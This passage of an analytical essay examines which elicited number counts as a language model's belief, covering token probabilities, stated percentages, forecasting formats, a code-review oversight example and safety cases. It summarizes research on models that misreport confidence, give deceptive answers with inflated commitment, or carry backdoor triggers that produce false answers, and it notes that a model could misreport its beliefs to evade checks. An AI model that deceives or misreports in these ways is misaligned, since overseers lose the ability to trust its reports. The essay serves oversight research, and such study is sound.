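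This is the best evidence so far that answers in several formats can come from one source. But all the questions concern yes/no events, so the study doesn't test whether quantiles, bins and samples of a quantity share a source. The answers might also agree because they all depend on the same features of a case, such as a patient's age, without the model forming a single estimate. Smolin and Wilder find that stated probabilities measure z fairly well, but their statistical model uses those same probabilities to set the scale of z. If a language model stated 80% whenever 60% would better summarize its evidence, z would be too high as well, and the language model's decisions would appear to follow the wrong threshold.

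## Which answer should count as the model's belief

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence. If a forecaster thinks there is an 8% chance of more than 200 measles cases, their credence in that claim is 8%. Researchers often write about language models' credences in the same way. But when a model gives a 16% chance to 2,000 or more cases in fixed bins, and only 5% of its sampled answers are that high, it isn't clear which number is its credence, or whether either is.

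In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally. They think models may well have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual measurements (stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and token probabilities) could be generally wrong even if models do have credences.

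### What a belief has to do

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief. Accuracy means being right on questions that the model should be able to answer, such as whether Paris is in France. Coherence means that the belief obeys the rules of probability and stays the same when someone rewords the question. Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects, so one developed on city locations also works on medicine. Use means that the model uses the belief to produce its output. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and all four can also be applied to a response format.

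No single criterion is enough to identify a model's beliefs. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to be accurate on simple facts. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that matched the truth only in the original sentences. Coherence is not enough either, because a record of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

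A model can also meet one criterion and fail another. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tested whether a model's probability of a disease equaled the weighted average of its probabilities for subgroups of patients. Models whose decisions fit their stated probabilities well did not necessarily pass this test.

### Token probabilities as the belief

Token probabilities produce everything a model writes, including any percentage it states, so they seem to meet the use criterion automatically. Some evidence also suggests that they are more accurate than stated percentages. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found stated confidence less reliable than confidence recovered from token probabilities, and more prone to overconfidence. This isn't a general rule, though, because in Kim and Kang's experiments the prompt determined which of the two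 ranked answers better.

Keeling and Street object that token probabilities apply to pieces of text, while credences apply to claims about the world. Suppose someone asks a model whether there will be more than 200 measles cases, and the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.50, "yes" with 0.10, "No" with 0.20, "Probably" with 0.15 and something else with 0.05. If the credence is the probability of "Yes", it is 50%. If we add words with the same meaning, it is 60%. If we also ignore everything except yes and no answers, it is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. This last rule discards "Probably", although it also expresses an opinion. Including it would mean combining its 15% probability with the degree of confidence it expresses, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this.

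The asker can get a well-defined number by restricting the answer to two letters, averaging over several wordings and reading the probabilities at a temperature of 1, the usual setting in training. This doesn't make the number a belief about measles, because token probabilities also produce fiction and role-play. A model told to play someone who thinks the Earth is flat will give "flat" a high probability. The argument from behavior therefore shows that token probabilities cause the answer, but we need further evidence that they measure how likely the model takes the answer to be true.

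### The stated distribution as the belief

A stated probability refers directly to the event, so nobody has to convert words into credences, and the model can reason before giving it. Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence for counting it as the model's belief. They compared how well a model's stated probability alone predicted its other replies with how well all its remaining replies together did. In the best models, the stated probability's ranking of cases beat chance by over 90% of the margin that the remaining replies achieved. For example, if the remaining replies together ranked 90% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%, the stated probability alone would rank at least 86% correctly. The stated probabilities could still be wrong, because this result only measures ranking.

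Keeling and Street raise a different problem. A single reply can't be the credence itself, because the model draws its stated confidence at random from several percentages it could have written. Averaging many replies deals with the randomness, but the model may still be imitating how a confident or cautious person writes. Researchers can discourage this in people by paying them according to a proper scoring rule. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model can't receive the money, and we have no reason to think it would want it.

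Telling a model about a scoring rule also seems to have little effect on its answers. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, the researchers used one prompt to tell models that squared error would determine the score. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the ordinary prompt, but Llama 4 Scout's answers changed more.

Decisions can also be used to check whether a stated probability guides a model. If it does, the model's choices should shift toward the action that suits the event as the probability rises. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, the choices were compatible with this condition in 15 of 16 combinations of model and disease data. The models did less well on the paper's other test, mentioned earlier, in which knowing the model's choice should not improve a prediction of the diagnosis based on its stated probability.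 Adding the choice reduced the squared error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

The paper also proves that if a model passes both tests, this kind of data cannot distinguish it from a nearly rational decision maker who holds the stated probability. This result is useful, but it raises a concern for oversight, because a sufficiently capable model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

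### An internal state as the belief

This possibility is one reason to look inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein add that researchers have far better access to a network's activations than to a person's brain, and can change those activations to see the effect. They also argue that a system trained to predict text could still track truth, since doing so could help it predict text. Evolution similarly favored reproduction, and people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce.

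On one view, token probabilities and stated percentages are indirect measurements of the model's belief. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* formalizes this view by treating the model's credence as hidden and each format as a different estimator of it. Kumaran and colleagues decoded a model's activations from just before it answered and concluded that stated confidence and token probabilities are both "lossy readouts" of a richer internal representation.

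Researchers can't easily tell when they have found the right representation, because they can check a probe only on settled facts, where truth coincides with being easy to verify online or widely accepted. Herrmann and Levinstein propose applying all four criteria together. A researcher could find a candidate representation on one subject, test it on another and then alter it to see whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge some evidence against uniformity. Other researchers found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false statements can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

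Even if the search succeeded, an activation of 3.7 would not translate naturally into a probability, so researchers would have to fit a scale to either true outcomes or the model's own replies. Fitting to outcomes may produce a better forecast than any the model could state, while fitting to stated percentages brings back any distortion in them. For now, internal measurements are more useful for checking what a report depends on than for replacing it.

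### Answers made on request

The contradictions between the model's answers in separate chats suggest that it may have no belief about next year's measles cases until someone asks, and may then construct an answer that depends on the prompt.

Smolin and Wilder tested a version of this idea. For 30 cases in each of three areas, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without committing to a number, then asked for a probability several times after each line of reasoning. About half the variance in a model's probabilities for the same case came from which line of reasoning it had followed. If the probabilities had a standard deviation of 10 points, removing that half would reduce it to about 7. This is a reason to distinguish what a model tends to believe from what it believes in one conversation, after a particular line of reasoning.

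In the same experiment, though, replies given after one line of reasoning still helped predict replies given after another, which would be unlikely if the model constructed each answer from nothing. They usually predicted less well than replies from the same line did. Smolin and Wilder appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if assuming that it does predicts its behavior well enough. By this standard, the strongest models have beliefs about yes/no events. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic can accept all these predictions and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

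The skeptical position is more convincing for weaker models and for whole distributions over quantities, where nobody has shown that bins, quantiles and samples come from the same source. Still, a ministry can't use it to choose a distribution, because a number the model constructs on request can be a good forecast.

### A choice that depends on use

A user can ask what an elicited probability is for instead of what the model really believes. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups models' failures by what researchers measure and what that measurement ought to match.

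| Type of miscalibration | What researchers measure | What it should match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilistic | Sampled outcomes | A distribution given in the request |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct |
| Distributional | The spread of valid outputs | A reference distribution, such as people's answers |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own ability | Its actual success |

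As the table shows, the best format depends on what it is used for. Repeated sampling can be the right thing to examine when a user wants varied stories, but a poor way to measure the chance that a fact is correct.

Hu and colleagues discuss the objection that the four types are separate problems with separate causes. They reply that all four share an inability to represent uncertainty accurately, and that fixing each one alone leaves this inability in place. The sampling experiments are hard to reconcile with a single shared inability, because models that couldn't draw from a 70/30 distribution could describe it exactly. The framework is more persuasive as a set of tests than as an explanation based on one underlying fault, and Hu and colleagues present it as diagnostic rather than causal.

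A more serious objection is that if the answer depends on its use, people can pick whichever number suits them. A developer who wants to release a model could always find a use for the lowest estimate of risk. The user can prevent this by choosing the purpose and the test before seeing the numbers. Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a credence from merely eliciting a well-calibrated probability. A forecaster needs only the well-calibrated probability, but an overseer who wants to know whether a model is honest also needs to measure its credence, because a model could be well calibrated by imitating someone who is.

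### Choosing a format for forecasts

To choose a format for forecasting, the user should collect questions that resemble the ones they plan to ask and whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. The model answers each question in every candidate format, in separate calls. The user fits a correction for each format on half of the questions, such as widening intervals that are too narrow, then applies it to the other half and scores the results with a proper scoring rule. The format with the best score is the one to use, whether or not its answers express a belief.

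In a small sample, one format can look better than another by chance. Suppose two formats' Brier scores differ by 0.02 on average, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. It takes 225 questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.015. Among eight equally good formats with independent chance errors of that size, the winner will look about 0.02 better than it is, on average. Scoring the winner again on new questions removes this advantage.

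Averaging two formats can beat both. For probabilities p and q and an outcome o of 0 or 1,

((p + q)/2 − o)² = ½(p − o)² + ½(q − o)² − ¼(p − q)².

The average forecast therefore always scores better than the average of the two scores, by a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. For the ministry's 16% and 5%, the gain is only 0.003. With a gap of 30 points, it is 0.0225. If one format has a Brier score of 0.20, the other 0.22, and their forecasts always differ by 30 points, the average forecast has a score of 0.21 − 0.0225 = 0.1875, which is better than either format alone.

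Averaging beats the better format only if the difference between the two scores is smaller than half the mean squared gap. It helps most when the formats are about equally good and make different errors. If both depend on the same mistaken fact, they will give similar numbers and the average will be wrong too. Averaging in a much worse format, such as raw token probabilities that post-training has concentrated on one option, also does little good. The same formula holds for the CRPS when the user averages whole distributions, with the integral of the squared gap between the cumulative curves replacing (p − q)².

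### One code change, three numbers

In oversight, a person often has to decide a case before the outcome is known. Suppose a model reviews a code change, and an engineer asks whether the change breaks a check that blocks unauthorized requests. When asked for a probability, the model states 10%. When asked for a yes or no in 50 separate calls, it answers "no" every time, and the token probability of "yes" is 1%.

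The three numbers are consistent with each other. A reviewer who sees a 10% risk should answer "no" every time when asked for the more likely answer, as in the election example. Fifty "no" answers are also likely if "yes" has a token probability of 1%, since the chance is 0.99^50, or about 61%. But if the model were drawing its answers at random from a 10% belief, the chance of 50 "no" answers would be about 0.5%.

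From the 50 answers, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the model would answer "yes" to this prompt less than 5.8% of the time. The risk itself could be higher than 5.8%, because the answers are compatible with any risk that the model puts below 50%. They also don't count as 50 independent reviews, since the same model may overlook the same problem in every call.

The token probability gives a more precise estimate of how often the model would answer "yes" if the engineer samples at a temperature of 1. The engineer could also use it to estimate the risk that a change will break the check, but only with evidence from earlier changes. Suppose the engineer finds 400 earlier changes for which "yes" had a probability of about 1%, and 32 of them broke the check. A token probability of 1% would then indicate a risk of about 8%, give or take 1.4 points. If the model reasons before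 answering, the 1% may mean only that it had already concluded "no" in its reasoning.

Of the three, only the stated 10% is meant as an estimate of the risk, and it still has to be compared with past results. If about 10 of every 100 earlier changes rated 10% broke the check, the engineer can take the figure at face value. If only one did, the model overestimates the risk.

The choice of number affects whether the engineer should do a careful review. Suppose the review takes one hour and a broken check wastes 40 hours. The review is worthwhile if the risk is above 1/40, or 2.5%. Skipping it loses four hours on average if the risk is 10%, but only 24 minutes if the risk is 1%. Without any record, the engineer should do the review, because neither the 50 answers nor the token probability is a good reason to dismiss the stated 10%.

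The engineer can also test which number guides the model's decisions. In one of Smolin and Wilder's formats, the model can take a bet that gains 19 points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. For a bet that the change breaks the check, the expected gain is

19p − (1 − p) = 20p − 1,

which is +1 point at a 10% risk and −0.8 points at 1%. Taking the bet therefore fits the stated probability, and refusing fits the token probability. Two other prompts should lead to the same decision. One tells the model to flag the change if the risk is above 5%, and the other says that a missed break costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described a bet, so the engineer should try all three.

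None of this protects against a model whose answers are biased toward getting the change approved. If the model wrote the change, or could gain if it is approved, a high stated risk deserves more trust than a low one. The engineer should then rely on testing the check on requests it ought to block.

### Moving the report without moving the rest

Instructions can change how firmly a model says it could defend an answer without changing how likely it says the answer is to be correct. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate each answer on belief, meaning how likely it was to be correct, and commitment, meaning how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. Both ratings used ten categories with values from 0.05 to 0.95.

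When prompted to give a false answer that appeared honest, Qwen3-32B rated its deceptive answers to ethical dilemmas 0.07 for belief and 0.44 for commitment. When it was also told to report the highest confidence it could justify, commitment rose to 0.85 and belief fell to 0.05. Commitment rose in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, while average belief changed by at most 0.035.

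Commitment rose partly because the prompt asked for high confidence. The low belief is more informative, but the prompt also indicated that the answers were supposed to be false. Asad and colleagues therefore showed the answers to the same models in a new chat without the instruction. Belief remained low, between 0.05 and 0.27 for the reported groups of instructed false answers.

Belief and commitment also diverged when no prompt asked for a falsehood. Asad and colleagues used scenarios that put models under pressure to mislead, and had GPT-5-Nano identify the deceptive answers. For Qwen and GLM-4.7-Flash, average commitment was higher than average belief in every group of deceptive answers and in none of the groups of other answers. Low belief also distinguished Qwen's deceptive answers from its other answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88 on two datasets, compared with 0.72 and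 0.73 for low commitment.

Part of this success may come from detecting wrong answers rather than deception. The monitor had the correct answers and normally cleared any reply that matched them, so most answers counted as deceptive were also wrong. Belief ratings could still help an overseer, but they may miss a misleading answer made up of true statements.

Commitment matters to users because it is related to how convincing an answer is. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing the ratings, they said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. An overseer who asks a model how confident it is, without specifying confidence in what, may get a rating of this commitment. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer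 is right.

Training can have the same effect as instructions. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples without confidence ratings, in which the preferred answer to a dilemma was the unethical one. When the model answered deceptively on two other datasets, its commitment was about 0.10 higher than before the training, while its belief had hardly changed. The share of these deceptive answers with commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40% on one dataset and from 8% to 37% on the other.

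In another test, training also changed the belief ratings. Asad and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B with this trigger gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For the Qwen model, none of the confidence measures separated false answers from correct ones. Either the training changed what the model treats as true, or it taught the model to rate false answers as if they were true, and the ratings alone don't show which.

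The opposite problem could arise if a developer trained a model on stated probabilities alone. The reward could improve because the model evaluates each case better, or because it learns to turn the same evaluation into a different number. The steering experiments on Gemma's confidence ratings suggest that evaluating an answer and writing the rating depend on different layers, so training could mainly change how the model writes the rating.

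In the code example, suppose a developer penalizes the reviewing model for false alarms, and its stated probability falls from 10% to 2%. If the model still takes the bet at 19 to 1, the training has probably changed the report more than the estimate behind it. To check, the developer could compare decisions, token probabilities and stated quantiles before and after training on stated percentages. It would also help to keep at least one format out of training, since a format rewarded in training is no longer an independent check.

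### Probabilities in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim might be that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied how to attach probabilities to such claims and used a language model to produce some of the probabilities.

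Their method imitates a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The panel consisted of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, run at a temperature of 1.5 and playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 points, or after five rounds. The final probability was an average that gave more weight to members whose estimates changed less between rounds.

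Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus and found it better calibrated than the platform's human forecasters. Its probabilities were also less extreme. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative, so comparing Brier scores for both groups would be fairer. The humans also had the advantage of forecasting just before each question closed, when they could use news the model had never seen.

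The panel then estimated the probability of eight doubts about a safety case. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the possibility that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning. The standard deviations over ten runs were between 4 and 7 points, which Barrett and colleagues take as a sign of consistency. But they measure only how much the answers vary when the same model repeats the same procedure, not the effect of asking in another format or using another model, and copies that see each other's answers tend to converge anyway. Several of the doubts also can't be checked against outcomes. For example, "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" doesn't specify which risks, or by when.

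Small errors matter because a safety case combines many claims. Barrett and colleagues calculate that an argument with seven independent parts, all of which must hold, needs about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall, since 0.993^7 is 0.95. A model that answers in whole percentages can't give 99.3%. Answering 99% for every part gives 93% overall, and answering 100% gives 100%. With a histogram of 20 counters, the highest value below certainty is 95%, which gives 70% overall. The response format alone could therefore determine whether the argument meets its target.

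Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such high confidence in claims about the future. They see more value in making the estimates, which can expose weak points in the argument. A probability elicited from a model seems well suited to that purpose, for instance in deciding which doubts to investigate first. It is much weaker support for the final decision to release a system, particularly if the model is the system being assessed.

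### What to disclose with the number

Anyone who reports a probability elicited from a model should include enough detail for readers to repeat the measurement and judge how much to trust it. For the code change, a report could read: "The model gave a 10% chance that this change lets through a request the check should block. It reasoned before writing the percentage. In 20 separate calls at the default temperature, the median was 10% and the range was 4% to 25%. When asked for yes or no, it answered 'no' in all 50 calls and gave the 'yes' token a probability of 1%. Of 200 earlier changes rated 10%, 18 broke the check. We don't know whether the developer trained the model on such ratings."

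The full record should also contain the exact prompt, the model version, the documents available to the model, the sampling settings and any rule for discarding, rescaling or averaging replies. The sampling settings should be included because they can make a model's answers look more consistent, as Keeling and Street point out.

Hu and colleagues want developers to resume publishing calibration curves, which compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included such curves, but Hu and colleagues found no later major release that explicitly evaluated calibration. Developers would need to state the response format used for each curve, since a curve for token probabilities doesn't show how far to trust the percentages a model writes.

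The report should also include the formats that the team tried and didn't use. If four formats gave 1%, 3%, 8% and 10% for the same risk, readers of a safety case that gives only the 1% can't see the disagreement, even if every detail of that one measurement is public.
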